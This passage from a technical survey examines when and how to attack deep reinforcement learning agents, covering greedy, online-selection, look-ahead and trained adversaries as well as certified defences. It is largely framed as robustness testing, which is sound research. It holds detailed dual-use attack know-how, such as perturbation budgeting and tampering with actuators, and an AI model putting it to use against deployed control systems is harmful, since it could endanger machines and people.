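where $u$ is the difference between the two $Q$ estimates. In the earlier Pong example, $G$ is 0.01 with the ball far away and 1.5 with the ball at the paddle. If the gradient norm is the same in both states, only the fraction matters. With $\tau = 1$ it is 0.0025 for the distant ball and 0.22 for the ball at the paddle, which is the right order. With $\tau = 0.1$ it is 0.025 and 0.000005, so the harmless state scores over 5,000 times as high as the dangerous one.

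At the lower temperature, the softmax assigns almost all the probability to "up" when the ball is at the paddle, and a small change to the image hardly affects that probability. In general, the fraction is largest when $G$ is about $1.5\,\tau$ and shrinks towards 0 for wider gaps. An attacker who sets the temperature too low will therefore overlook the most damaging mistakes, including those she could force.

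She can avoid the softmax by computing a separate gradient for each alternative action $a'$. She uses it to check whether a perturbation within $\varepsilon$ can remove the preferred action's lead over $a'$, and scores the time step by the largest loss among the actions that pass this check. In the earlier example with three movements, gradient norms of 100 and $\varepsilon = 0.004$ would let her remove a lead of up to 0.4, which is enough for "stay", which trails by 0.2, but not for "down". The score is therefore 0.2. This method takes one backward pass per alternative and gives only an estimate, because the perturbation may lead the agent to choose a third action.

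Continuous actions don't need a substitute, because a steering angle changes gradually with the image. The attacker follows the corrected gradient of Zhang and colleagues, which runs from the critic back through the policy network,

$$g_t = -\left(\frac{\partial \pi(x_t)}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_a Q(s_t,a)\Big|_{a=\pi(x_t)} .$$

One of the attacks in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses this gradient. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also includes attacks that use critics among its baselines. One of these, Max-Cost, raises the predicted safety cost instead of lowering the predicted return, and the same score would work there with cost in place of lost return. Another baseline, Maximal Action Difference, pushes the action as far as possible from the normal one. Its gradient would be a poor guide to timing, since a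 large change of action may be harmless.

These attacks also assume that the attacker can vary the input gradually. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025), which alters the environment's starting state instead of the observations, notes that gradients may be unusable when states are discrete. It therefore uses a search that scores candidate changes by the attack's objective.

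### A greedy attack without action values

An attacker may know the victim's policy but have no estimate of $Q$ and no copy of the environment to learn one from. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, designed a greedy attack for this case, called the policy attack. Wang starts from the problem of finding the whole sequence of perturbations that minimises the victim's expected return, considers it intractable, and replaces it with a separate problem in each state:

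$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_a \pi(a \mid x+\delta)\, Q^\pi(s,a).$$

This is the same as maximising the damage for a victim that samples its actions. To remove $Q^\pi$, Wang assumes that the policy is optimal among policies with at least a certain entropy in each state. Such a policy has a softmax form, $\pi(a \mid x) \propto e^{Q^\pi(s,a)/\mu_s}$ with $\mu_s > 0$, so

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mu_s \log \pi(a \mid x) + c_s .$$

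The constant $c_s$ is the same for every action and drops out. The positive factor $\mu_s$ doesn't change which perturbation is best in a given state. What remains is to maximise the cross entropy between the perturbed and the unperturbed policy,

$$-\sum_a \pi(a \mid x+\delta)\,\log \pi(a \mid x),$$

which is large when the perturbed victim favours actions it would normally avoid. The attacker needs only the policy network, and she solves the problem with PGD from a random starting point. (The printed pseudocode has the sign the wrong way round and, taken literally, would push the victim towards its preferred action.)

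Suppose the victim normally gives three actions the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. One perturbation would change these to 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, and a second would change them to 0.65, 0.20 and 0.15. The policy attack picks the first because its cross entropy is higher (1.62 versus 0.90). An attack that only tries to make the least likely action more likely picks the second, even though the victim would still usually take its best action.

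Contrary to Wang's claim, the attack isn't guaranteed to make an optimal victim take its worst action in every state, because that action may be out of reach within $\varepsilon$. The assumption about the policy is also strong, since PPO training doesn't necessarily produce exactly this softmax form.

The experiments used PPO agents in three Atari games, with seven steps of PGD and an ℓ∞ bound of 4 grey levels out of 255. Wang compared the policy attack with two PGD attacks, one away from the most likely action and one towards the least likely action. Each result is an average over 2,500 episodes, with five trained agents per game. The last column shows results for agents that were attacked during the final two thirds of their training.

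| Perturbation | Boxing | Space Invaders | Carnival | Space Invaders, trained under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 2,836 | 4,387 | 2,408 |
| Random | 98.7 | 2,846 | 4,389 | 2,445 |
| Against the most likely action | 11.2 | 133 | 766 | 2,148 |
| Towards the least likely action | −8.9 | 68 | 524 | 2,250 |
| Policy attack | −5.7 | 63 | 542 | 1,975 |

Against ordinary agents, aiming at the least likely action did slightly more damage than the policy attack in Boxing and Carnival. But against agents trained to resist perturbations, tested with three training methods and three games, the policy attack gave the lowest return in seven of nine cases, though often by a small margin. We would expect this if attacks often can't force a robust agent to take the worst action, because the policy attack also gains from forcing the second-worst.

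The policy attack perturbs every state and has no step limit. Adding a limit is difficult because the factor $\mu_s$ varies from state to state and the attacker doesn't know it, although it makes no difference when she compares perturbations within one state. If the victim gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their values differ by $\mu_s \ln 9$, or about $2.2\,\mu_s$. This is 0.22 points where $\mu_s = 0.1$ and 4.4 points where $\mu_s = 2$, although the victim's probabilities are identical. An attacker who ranked time steps by cross entropy would treat the two states as equally valuable to attack. She can choose how to perturb a given state from the policy alone, but to choose when to attack she also needs some information about the size of the rewards.

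Wang ran the PGD attack from 50 random starting points in each of 50,000 states and found that, for ordinary agents, different starting points often led to very different perturbed policies. A damage estimate from a single run may therefore be too low because of an unlucky start, so an attacker with enough compute should keep the most damaging of several runs at each time step before comparing time steps.

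### The best K steps are known only at the end

Step 4 of the procedure requires knowing whether a damage estimate is among the $K$ largest of the episode, but the attacker can't know this during the episode. As with the preference gap, she may use up her attack steps too early or hold some back for a better moment.

In *ACReL* (2021), a trained adversary with a limited budget interferes with an agent on its way to a goal near lava. In some episodes, the adversary used its whole budget at the start, failed to push the agent into the lava and had no further influence. In others, it saved part of the budget until the agent had to pass close to the lava, and used it there.

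Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues (2021) studied this difficulty in *Online Adversarial Attacks* for classifiers that receive a stream of inputs. They treated it as the $k$-secretary problem, in which an employer interviews $n$ candidates in random order, may hire $k$ of them, and must accept or reject each one immediately. Each candidate is an input, its value is the loss that perturbing it would cause, and $k$ corresponds to the step limit $K$.

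Their algorithm, VIRTUAL+, has a sampling phase and a selection phase.

1. The attacker watches the first $t$ inputs without attacking and keeps a reference list of the $k$ highest values.
2. When a later value is at least as high as the lowest one on the list, she attacks that input. The new value joins the list and the lowest one drops out.
3. She stops after $k$ attacks.

Suppose $k = 2$ and the values in the sampling phase are 3, 7, 5 and 1, so the list is 7 and 5. The next values are 6, 4, 9 and 8. She attacks at 6, and the list becomes 7 and 6. She passes over 4 and attacks at 9, so she has no attacks left when 8 arrives. Her total is 15, while the two best values after the sampling phase add up to 17. The older algorithm VIRTUAL updates the list in the same way but attacks only when the value that drops out came from the sampling phase. It would attack at 6, skip 9 and attack at 8,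 for a total of 14.

The guarantee compares the attacker's expected total with the best total available to someone who knew the whole stream in advance. For long streams in random order, VIRTUAL+ achieves at least 42.7% of that best total for $k = 2$, 45.7% for $k = 3$ and 47.7% for $k = 4$. Mladenovic and colleagues prove that no earlier algorithm with a single threshold does as well for these values of $k$. Under their formula, the best sampling phase for $k = 2$ is about 38% of the stream, so in a Pong game of 1,250 time steps the attacker would watch for almost 480 steps before perturbing anything.

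They extend the result to an attacker with only noisy estimates of the values. If an input that is truly among the best $k$ has probability at least $\gamma$ of also ranking among the best $k$ by its estimate, the guarantee is at least $\gamma$ times the original. With $\gamma = 0.8$ and $k = 2$, it is still 34%. The first-order score $\varepsilon\|g_t\|_1$ is such an estimate, but the proof also requires the estimates to be independent, and those for neighbouring frames of a game are not independent.

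Mladenovic and colleagues tested the algorithm on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). The attacker computed perturbations and their values on a substitute classifier and submitted only the selected images to the target. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 selected images that fooled the target.

| Images | Perturbation | Random choice | VIRTUAL+ | Choice with the whole stream known |
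|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 45.7 | 82.9 | 83.6 |
| MNIST | PGD | 67.9 | 49.7 | 49.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 59.2 | 85.2 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 68.6 | 79.5 | 79.9 |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 65.0 | 95.8 | 96.2 |
| ImageNet | PGD | 73.8 | 76.4 | 76.8 |

Having to choose online hurt the attacker very little here, much less than the guarantee allows for. The perturbation method made a bigger difference. PGD beat FGSM on all three sets when the attacker chose at random, but FGSM beat PGD on all three when she used VIRTUAL+. Mladenovic and colleagues explain that many PGD perturbations with a very high loss on the substitute fail on the target, so the loss is misleading for choosing which ones to submit. This is a good argument for choosing timing and perturbation together, because the perturbation method that works best at random moments may not work best when the attacker selects her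 moments.

On MNIST with PGD, selection even did worse than chance. The paper describes the baseline in the last column as choosing by the target's true losses, but that could hardly do worse than random, so the baseline probably also ranked images by the substitute's losses. If so, the column shows how little the algorithm loses by not knowing the future, but not how much it loses through bad estimates.

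An episode of a game differs from these streams in three ways that weaken the guarantee. Mladenovic and colleagues shuffled their images, whereas the frames of a game come in a fixed order and the valuable ones are clustered. If the estimated damage rises through 6, 7, 8 and 9 as the ball approaches the paddle, and the reference list is 5 and 4, an attacker with $k = 2$ uses both attacks at 6 and 7 and misses 8 and 9. The algorithm also needs the length of the stream to set $t$, but a successful attack can end an episode early. Finally, earlier attacks can change the value of later game states, whereas they don't affect the value of later images.

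A developer testing her own agent can use a simpler method. She can play several undisturbed episodes, record the estimated damage at every step, and set a threshold that about $K$ steps per episode exceed. For five attack steps in a Pong game of 1,250 steps, the top 0.4% of the recorded values would exceed it. This method doesn't depend on a random order, but it has no guarantee, and the threshold may be wrong once the attack has changed the game. Mladenovic and colleagues say that earlier sparse attacks, including that of Lin and colleagues, need several passes through the data. The strategically-timed attack needs them only to find a good threshold.

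### When the largest damage now is the wrong choice

Even an attacker with a perfect damage estimate for every step can choose badly. In the following invented example, a simulated car drives along a mountain road, and the attacker can attack at $K = 2$ steps.

| Time step | What the perturbation does | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Moves the car slightly towards the edge | 1 |
| 20 | Causes a steering error | 20 if the car is near the edge, otherwise 0 |
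| 30 | Causes a skid | 5 |
| 50 | Causes a skid | 5 |

In the undisturbed episode, attacks at steps 10, 20, 30 and 50 would do 1, 0, 5 and 5 damage. The greedy attacker chooses steps 30 and 50 and does 10 damage. Attacking at steps 10 and 20 would have done 21, because the attack at step 10 raises the damage possible at step 20 from 0 to 20. The greedy attacker misses this because she considers only the damages in the undisturbed episode.

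The damage at step 10 is only 1 because $Q^\pi$ is calculated as if the attacker leaves the victim alone afterwards, and the undisturbed car steers back to the middle of the road. A better gradient or a stronger perturbation method wouldn't help her, since the estimate is correct. A lower threshold would make her attack at step 10, but also at every other step where the damage is 1, most of which don't lead to greater damage later.

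A greedy attacker can miss any amount of damage in this way. If the steering error at step 20 did 2,000 damage instead of 20, the greedy attacker would still do 10. Greedy selection has a well-known guarantee only when attacks have diminishing returns, meaning that each one adds less damage the more the attacker has already made. If it is also true that no attack ever helps the victim, choosing the attack that adds the most damage each time achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible total. Two perturbations aimed at the same ball in Pong have diminishing returns, but the attack on the car does not, and neither do two wrong moves in a row that lose a point only together.

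*SAJA* is greedy even within a time step. It first finds the observation perturbation that lowers $Q$ the most, then holds it fixed and finds the best perturbation of the resulting action. The "joint" in its name refers to combining observation and action perturbations, not to choosing time steps.

How often one attack creates an opportunity for another in this way depends on the task. In the jamming experiments described earlier, planning helped greatly on the quadrotor and hardly at all on the two pole-balancing tasks. To find such opportunities, an attacker has to evaluate several perturbations together. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) does this by optimising a sequence of perturbations over a fixed number of future steps. Greedy attacks choose each perturbation separately, so a developer who tests an agent only with them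 may considerably overestimate its worst-case return.

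## One budget shared over time: look-ahead and whole-episode attacks

To find pairs of perturbations like those on the mountain road, an attacker has to plan several steps together. She could use the mixed integer problem of Lin and colleagues, which has a yes-or-no variable for whether to attack at each time step. Researchers still state the problem this way, for example in *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), which tests driving agents.

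The yes-or-no variables disappear if the limit applies to the total size of the perturbations instead of their number. The attacker has one budget $B$ for a stretch of time steps and decides how much of it to use at each. If she uses none at a step, $\delta_t = 0$ and that step isn't attacked, so the sizes determine the timing. Only continuous variables remain, and she can improve all of them by following a gradient. This is still joint selection, but larger perturbations now use up more of the budget, whereas a limit on the number of steps counts every perturbation equally.

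### Why some norms favour few attack steps

Let $c_t = \|\delta_t\|$ be the size of the perturbation at time step $t$. An ℓ1 budget limits the plain sum of the sizes, and an ℓ2 budget limits the root of the sum of their squares:

$$\sum_t c_t \le B \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sqrt{\sum_t c_t^2} \le B .$$

Suppose damage is proportional to perturbation size, at 4 per unit at one time step and 3 per unit at another, and $B = 1$. Under the ℓ1 budget, shifting any perturbation from the second step to the first increases the damage, so the attacker uses the whole budget on the first and does 4 damage. Under the ℓ2 budget, she does the most damage with sizes of 0.8 at the first step and 0.6 at the second, for a total of 5. Because the ℓ2 budget squares the sizes, increasing a small perturbation uses less of the budget than increasing a large one by the same amount, so she does more damage by perturbing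 at both steps.

If the damage per unit is $w_t$, the best sizes under an ℓ2 budget are $c_t = B\,w_t/\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same proportional rule for an attack that instead corrupts the recorded data an agent learns from.

The difference is even larger when a perturbation has to reach some size $c$ before the victim changes its action. An ℓ1 budget of $B$ then allows $B/c$ changed actions, while an ℓ2 budget of $B$ allows $(B/c)^2$. With $B = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, the attacker can change 10 actions under ℓ1 and 100 under ℓ2.

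*TCRL* (2026) links time steps without a shared budget. The size of each perturbation sets the bound on the next, so the attacker can build up to larger perturbations gradually.

### The myopic attack on actions

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues designed an attack with a shared budget in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The attack perturbs continuous actions instead of observations, so the attacker doesn't need to fool the victim's network. The victim chooses $a_t$ and the environment carries out $a_t + \delta_t$, as if someone had tampered with a machine's motors. The attacker knows the victim's network and has a copy of the environment.

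They first define a myopic attack, which serves as the baseline. At each time step the attacker solves

$$\min_{\|\delta_t\|_p \le b}\; \Big[\, r(s_t,\, a_t+\delta_t) + \sum_{k>t} r(s_k, a_k) \Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward function and the victim acts undisturbed after step $t$. This maximises the single-step damage, as a greedy attack does, but with the same bound $b$ at every step and no choice of when to attack. She moves the action a small distance in the direction that lowers the reward fastest, then shrinks the change to fit the bound.

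The attacker doesn't know the reward function, so she needs a substitute. For a victim trained by double DQN, she uses its $Q$ estimates. For a PPO victim, she uses the probability density its policy gives the action, assuming that likely actions are good ones. This assumption is weaker when she compares time steps, because the density measures how unusual an action is for this victim, not how many points it would lose. Wang's policy attack has the same difficulty with timing.

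*Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) reports average returns for the myopic attack in Lunar Lander, where the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. Landing and then keeping the engines off scores 2.5 to 3, and crashing scores below 1. A PPO agent averaged 2.21 without an attack. The attack had a budget of 1 per step, which is large because each of the two engine controls only ranges from −1 to 1. It reduced the agent's average to 0.74 under an ℓ1 bound and 0.60 under an ℓ2 bound. Agents trained under the same attacks averaged 2.39 and 2.00, respectively, while under attack.

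### Planning a window of time steps

In the look-ahead attack, the attacker plans a whole sequence of perturbations $\Delta = [\delta_t, \dots, \delta_{t+H}]$ up to a horizon $H$:

$$\min_{\|\Delta\|_{p,q} \le B}\; \Big[ \sum_{k=t}^{t+H} r(s_k,\, a_k+\delta_k) + \sum_{k>t+H} r(s_k, a_k) \Big] .$$

The constraint uses a mixed norm, which measures the perturbations in two stages:

$$\|\Delta\|_{p,q} = \Big(\sum_j \|\delta_j\|_q^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} .$$

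The inner norm $q$ measures the size of the perturbation at each time step across the action's dimensions, such as the lander's two engine controls. The outer norm $p$ combines these sizes over time. The attacker can therefore concentrate on one engine while spreading the attack over many steps, or spread the attack across both engines while concentrating on a few steps.

At every time step she does the following.

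1. She sets her copy of the environment to the current state and lets a copy of the victim play ahead to the horizon.
2. At each simulated step, she computes a perturbation by gradient, ignoring the budget.
3. She projects the list of perturbation sizes onto the budget $B$, which gives each step its own allowance.
4. She shrinks each perturbation to its allowance, dividing it among the action's dimensions according to the inner norm.
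5. She applies only the first perturbation to the real action, subtracts its size from $B$ and shortens the horizon by one. Then she plans again from the state the game has actually reached.

When the horizon reaches zero, the attacker starts a new window with a full budget. Replanning after every step keeps prediction errors from building up, and control engineers have long done the same to control industrial processes.

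The projection in step 3 determines the timing. Suppose the perturbation sizes at three simulated steps are 3, 2 and 0.5, and $B = 3$. The ℓ1 projection subtracts the same amount from each and sets negative results to zero, which leaves 2, 1 and 0. The ℓ2 projection multiplies each by the same factor, which leaves 2.47, 1.65 and 0.41. Only the ℓ1 projection removes the attack at the third simulated step.

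The algorithm as printed solves an easier problem than the one stated. The attacker learns each step's allowance only after the simulation, so the copy runs ahead with the victim's unperturbed actions, and the planned perturbations don't affect the simulated states. On the mountain road, the simulated car would stay in the middle, and the attacker wouldn't see that a small push at step 10 makes a steering error at step 20 disastrous. She can still save budget for a more sensitive state later in the window, but her plan accounts for the effects of a perturbation only after it has happened.

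### Returns at equal budget

Lee and colleagues tested horizons of 5 and 10 on these tasks:

| Task | Victim | Budgets $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | PPO, double DQN | 3, 4, 5 |
| Bipedal Walker | PPO | 7, 8, 9 |
| Bipedal Walker | Double DQN | 3, 4, 5 |
| Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker | PPO | 2, 3, 4 |

The myopic attacker had a budget of $b = B/H$ at every step, so both attackers had the same total budget in a window. A third attack applied random perturbations with the same bound $b$. Each result covers ten episodes.

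Against a PPO victim in Lunar Lander with $B = 3$ and $H = 5$, only the look-ahead attack lowered the return. With $B = 5$, the myopic attack had a visible effect, but the look-ahead attack did far more harm. The look-ahead attack was generally stronger in the other tasks too. Its advantage stopped growing at high budgets, where the myopic attack was already very damaging. The returns appear only as box plots, which show the direction of the difference more clearly than its size.

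Part of the advantage may come from spending the budget early rather than from looking ahead. Even when all states in a window have equally strong gradients, so that an ideal plan would not favor any of them, an attacker who uses the ℓ2 projection and subtracts each perturbation's size from the budget spends most of it at the start of the window. With $B = 5$ and $H = 5$, the sizes would be 2.24, 1.38, 0.80, 0.41 and 0.17, while the myopic attacker spends 1 at each step. A strong perturbation followed by weaker ones may do more harm than five equal ones. Separating the two explanations would require a control that follows this declining schedule without any simulation, which Lee and colleagues didn't run.

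The effect of the horizon is also hard to interpret. Attacks with $H = 10$ were generally milder than those with $H = 5$ at the same $B$, but doubling the horizon halves the average budget per time step. The score also depended on how the victim failed. The PPO lander kept firing its engines and hovered, losing points for fuel over a long time. The double DQN lander crashed immediately, which ended the episode before it could lose many more points.

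### Few strong perturbations or many weak ones

Attacks that used the ℓ2 norm over time usually did more harm than those that used the ℓ1 norm. In most cases, the ℓ1 attack produced a few strong perturbations with pauses between them, and the agent used the pauses to recover. In Lunar Lander, the attack tended to switch off the main engine. Under the ℓ1 attack, the agent could often switch it on again during a pause, in time to avoid a free fall, but the ℓ2 attack left no such pause.

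Beyond a certain size, making a perturbation larger also has no further effect. According to Tan and colleagues, any main engine control value from −1 to 0 turns the engine off, so a perturbation that moves the control from 0.3 to −0.7 does no more than one that moves it to 0. The ℓ1 attack may also have left some of its budget unused. In one Lunar Lander episode, it stopped after about 30 time steps, although the attacker gets a new budget for every window.

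*CIVA* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with agents that use a world model, a learned simulation of their environment. These agents combine each observation with a memory of earlier ones, so the effects of greedy attacks on single frames don't easily accumulate. Concentrated attacks can still work in some environments. The critical point attack crashed a car in TORCS with a single attack step because, unlike a lander in mid-air, a car that has left the road can't recover.

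How the attack divides its budget among actions may be the most useful result for a developer, because it shows which motor to protect first. In most episodes, the attack used more of its budget on the lander's vertical engine than on its sideways engines. In one episode, it stopped perturbing the sideways engines after 270 time steps, when the lander had touched down and taken off again and pushing it sideways would have gained nothing. In Bipedal Walker, it used the most on the left hip.

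### The price of looking ahead

The attacker needs a copy of the environment that she can set to the victim's current state at every time step. Lee and colleagues did this by replaying all earlier actions from the beginning of the episode. In an episode of 1,000 time steps, this means replaying about 500,000 steps. The look-ahead takes only about 3,000 steps with $H = 5$, because the horizon shrinks from 5 to 1 within each window. The replay is unnecessary if the simulator can save and restore its state.

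A developer usually has such a simulator, but someone attacking a real machine doesn't. She would need a learned prediction model, which would have the same kind of errors that limited the enchanting attack. Replaying also works only if the copy reproduces every random event, so both environments start from the same random seed. This lets the attacker know about chance events in advance, such as a gust of wind, that a real attacker couldn't foresee.

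### Saving budget over a whole episode

The look-ahead attacker can't save budget beyond the end of her window. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar and colleagues instead gave the attacker a single ℓ2 budget to spend on observations at any point in the episode. Changing every pixel of one 84 × 84 image by one grey level uses about 0.33 of this budget. Doing so in 100 new frames uses 3.3, ten times as much, because the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squares.

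This attacker chooses each perturbation without simulating the future. Against a DQN victim, she uses the threshold $\lambda_Q$ to rule out actions that would do little damage. For each remaining action, she runs PGD in steps of length 0.01 until the victim would choose that action. She then forces the worst action whose perturbation fits within her remaining budget, or leaves the observation alone if none fits. A perturbation $\delta_t$ reduces her budget from $B$ to $\sqrt{B^2 - \|\delta_t\|_2^2}$.

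Stopping early makes the budget last. Ordinary PGD would keep pushing after a DQN victim has switched to the worse action, but this can't make that action any worse. Suppose $B = 0.5$ and the victim switches at a perturbation of size 0.12. The attacker then has $\sqrt{0.5^2 - 0.12^2} \approx 0.485$ left, and could change 17 actions in total with perturbations of size 0.12. If she used the whole budget on the first action, she would change only one.

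The threshold doesn't account for how large a perturbation each mistake needs. Suppose $B = 1$ and the first opportunity does 5 damage and needs a perturbation of size 0.9. Three later ones do 3 damage each and need a size of 0.5. If the attacker takes the first, she has enough budget left for a perturbation of size 0.44, which is too small for any of the others, so she does 5 damage in total. Skipping it would let her take the other three and do 9. No threshold achieves this, because any threshold low enough to include the three later mistakes also includes the first. Selecting by damage per squared size would work better here.

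For continuous actions, the penalty $\lambda\|\delta_t\|_2^2$ builds in this comparison, because $\lambda$ sets how much extra damage a further unit of budget must do to be worth using. If damage grows linearly with perturbation size and attacks don't change later states, using the same $\lambda$ at every step divides an ℓ2 budget optimally. In the earlier example with damages of 4 and 3 per unit, $\lambda = 2.5$ gives sizes of 0.8 and 0.6. The right $\lambda$ is hard to find before the episode begins. Kumar and colleagues tried three values of $\lambda$ in Mountain Car and three to six values of $\lambda_Q$ in the other tasks. They reported the most damaging result for each budget, so an attacker with only one attempt would probably do less well.

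The attack is fast because it avoids the simulation. On one graphics card, an attacked episode of one-point Pong took about a second. An episode of Mountain Car took 20 to 44 seconds, with up to 999 time steps and 100 gradient steps at each time step.

### A guarantee against every division of the budget

When an agent is defended with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, as described earlier, an attacker with total budget $B$ cannot lower its probability of winning from $p$ to below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma)$. This bound is the same however the attacker divides the budget over time.

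This holds because all the perturbations of an episode can be joined into one long vector, whose length is at most $B$ whether the attacker uses the whole budget on one frame or spreads it over all of them. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so a shift of length $B$ changes the distribution of what the victim observes by the same amount however the attacker divides the budget.

This argument covers a list of perturbations fixed in advance, but a real attacker can adapt. The victim's action reveals something about the noise it has just received, and the attacker can use this to choose the next perturbation. As a result, the observations no longer follow a shifted Gaussian distribution, and the usual proof for classifiers fails. To cover adaptive attackers, Kumar and colleagues first show that an attacker who chooses randomly does no better than the best deterministic one. They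 then move the budget of the last perturbation into the one before it, show that the worst-case bound stays the same, and repeat this until the whole budget is in one pixel of the first frame. Adapting therefore can't push the win probability below the value given by the formula.

The bound is also tight, because one game reaches it exactly. In this one-step game, the victim wins if the first number it observes is below a threshold. So the guarantee can't improve without further assumptions about the game, though most games are much less fragile than this one.

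The same formula gives a bound on the return. Suppose an unattacked agent scores at least 1 point with probability 0.99, at least 2 with probability 0.9, and 3 with probability 0.5. Its expected score is the sum of these probabilities, 2.39. Against any attacker with budget $B = \sigma$, the probabilities remain at least 0.91, 0.61 and 0.16, so the expected score is at least 1.68. In practice the probabilities are estimated, and Kumar and colleagues played 10,000 episodes to obtain lower bounds with 95% confidence.

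### Certified and measured returns

In a full game of Pong, unlike in the one-point version, the certified return of the noisy agents was no higher than the measured return of undefended agents under attack. The formula covers games in which one early perturbation ruins every later point, but in Pong each point is almost a fresh start. An attacker needs only $\sqrt{21}$, or about 4.6, times the budget to perturb each of 21 points as strongly as a single point. The guarantee at that larger budget requires much more noise, which the agent can't tolerate.

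Long episodes also weaken the guarantee when the attacker has a separate bound at each step. An attacker allowed an ℓ2 perturbation of size 0.1 per step has a total ℓ2 budget of 1 over 100 steps and 10 over 10,000 steps. *CROP* (2021) instead computes how large a perturbation the victim can withstand at each step without changing its action. If the attacker's bound is below the smallest of these values, the return can't change in a deterministic environment. If the bound is above that value, CROP has to search through the possible courses of the episode, whereas Kumar and colleagues let individual actions change and certify only the return.

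*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) recovers the guarantee of Kumar and colleagues as a special case and tightens it by computing the bound on the expected return directly. The improvement was clearest in the game Freeway and shrank as the noise increased. *ReCePS* also certifies agents against an ℓ1 budget on observations, although an ℓ2 guarantee for $B$ already covers this case, because a vector's ℓ2 norm is never larger than its ℓ1 norm.

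Their third guarantee applies to an attacker who may change only a limited number of actions, a constraint similar to the step limit $K$. The defended agent deliberately takes a wrong action with some probability, both in training and in use, so a few more wrong actions are harder to distinguish from its normal behaviour. Mu and colleagues tested this in CartPole against an attack timed by the preference gap.

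Noisy agents scored far above the guaranteed minimum when Kumar and colleagues attacked them, but the attack had a weakness because it computed each perturbation from the victim's $Q$ values averaged over 128 noise samples, while the victim acts on a single fresh sample. A perturbation that changes the preferred action on average may not change it for that sample, in which case the attacker uses up budget without changing the victim's action.

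Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) found in *Breaking the Barrier* that attacks poorly adapted to the noise can make noisy agents look safer than they are. They attacked their own noise-trained DQN agents at every step, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05. In Freeway, ordinary PGD lowered the return only from 34.0 to 32.0, but PGD that included the noise in its gradient calculation lowered it to 6.6. In Pong, even the adapted attack lowered the return only from 20.4 to 18.4. These agents choose actions by a vote over many noise samples, and the attacker has no shared budget, so the results don't settle how loose the whole-episode guarantee is.

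## Adversaries trained to decide when and how, 2020 to 2026

In the attacks with a shared budget, the attacker plans at most a short window ahead. She can take the whole episode into account if she first practises on the same victim over many episodes. This practice lets her learn which perturbations lower the victim's final score the most, much as the victim learned which moves win points. McMahan and colleagues showed that her problem is itself a decision process. With a step limit, its state only needs to also include the number of attack steps she has left.

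### One recursion for timing and perturbation

The earlier recursion optimises only the timing of a fixed perturbation method. To choose the perturbation as well, the attacker has to compare every perturbed observation that the bound allows. Let $V(s,k)$ be the lowest return she can expect from state $s$ with $k$ attack steps left. Then

$$V(s,k) = \min\Big\{ \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V(s',k) \mid a(x)\big],\;\; \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V(s',k-1) \mid a(x+\delta)\big] \Big\},$$

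where $s'$ is the next state. She either continues with $k$ attack steps, or attacks and continues with $k-1$, whichever leads to the lower return. With $k = 0$ she can only continue, so $V(s,0)$ is the undisturbed value $V^\pi(s)$.

On the mountain road from the earlier example, she can find the best plan by working backwards from the last opportunity. The table gives the damage she can still do, $V(s,0) - V(s,k)$, just before each opportunity.

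| Time step and position of the car | One attack step left | Two attack steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 | 5 | 10 |
| 20, in the middle of the road | 5 | 10 |
| 20, near the edge | 20 | 25 |
| 10 | 5 | 21 |

At step 10, the attacker should push the car towards the edge if she has two attack steps left, but wait for a skid if she has only one. The right decision in the same state therefore depends on $k$, the number of attack steps left, which the preference gap and the other threshold rules don't take into account.

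This method is exact if the state contains everything that affects the future, including the time left in a fixed-length episode and any perturbed images the victim still has in memory. The attacker then doesn't need to search through sets of time steps, because the best continuation depends only on $s$ and $k$. A game with 1,000 states, 100 time steps and $K = 5$ needs a table of 600,000 entries, which an ordinary computer can fill easily.

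If the victim in such a game picks from a list of actions, all perturbations that lead to the same action have the same effect on the game. So the attacker only has to find out which actions she can force within $\varepsilon$ in each state, and compare those.

Pong is far too large for a table. An observation has 28,224 pixels with 256 brightness levels each, and the number of possible observations is about 68,000 digits long. Most of these never occur in a game, but the attacker can't list the ones that do. She has to train a neural network on sampled episodes and hope that it does well on observations it hasn't encountered, so her solution is no longer exact. She also needs some way to narrow down the choice of perturbation, since each one consists of 28,224 numbers. The trained attacks differ most in how they do this.

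### A price for each attack step

The attacker can avoid tracking $k$ by minimising the victim's return plus a penalty $c$ for each attack step. A higher penalty makes her attack less often, but it controls the number of attack steps only indirectly. On the mountain road, she attacks at all four opportunities when $c$ is below 5, for a total damage of 31. When $c$ is between 5 and 10.5, she attacks only at steps 10 and 20, and above 10.5 she never attacks. No penalty makes a single attack step the best choice, although an attacker with $K = 1$ could still do 5 damage.

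*Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* addresses the same trade-off between harm and the number of attack steps. It treats timing as the key choice and argues that threshold rules ignore long-term effects. It trains the attacker with reinforcement learning to be both effective and stealthy, and proposes a metric that covers both.

### Planning ahead but attacking every step

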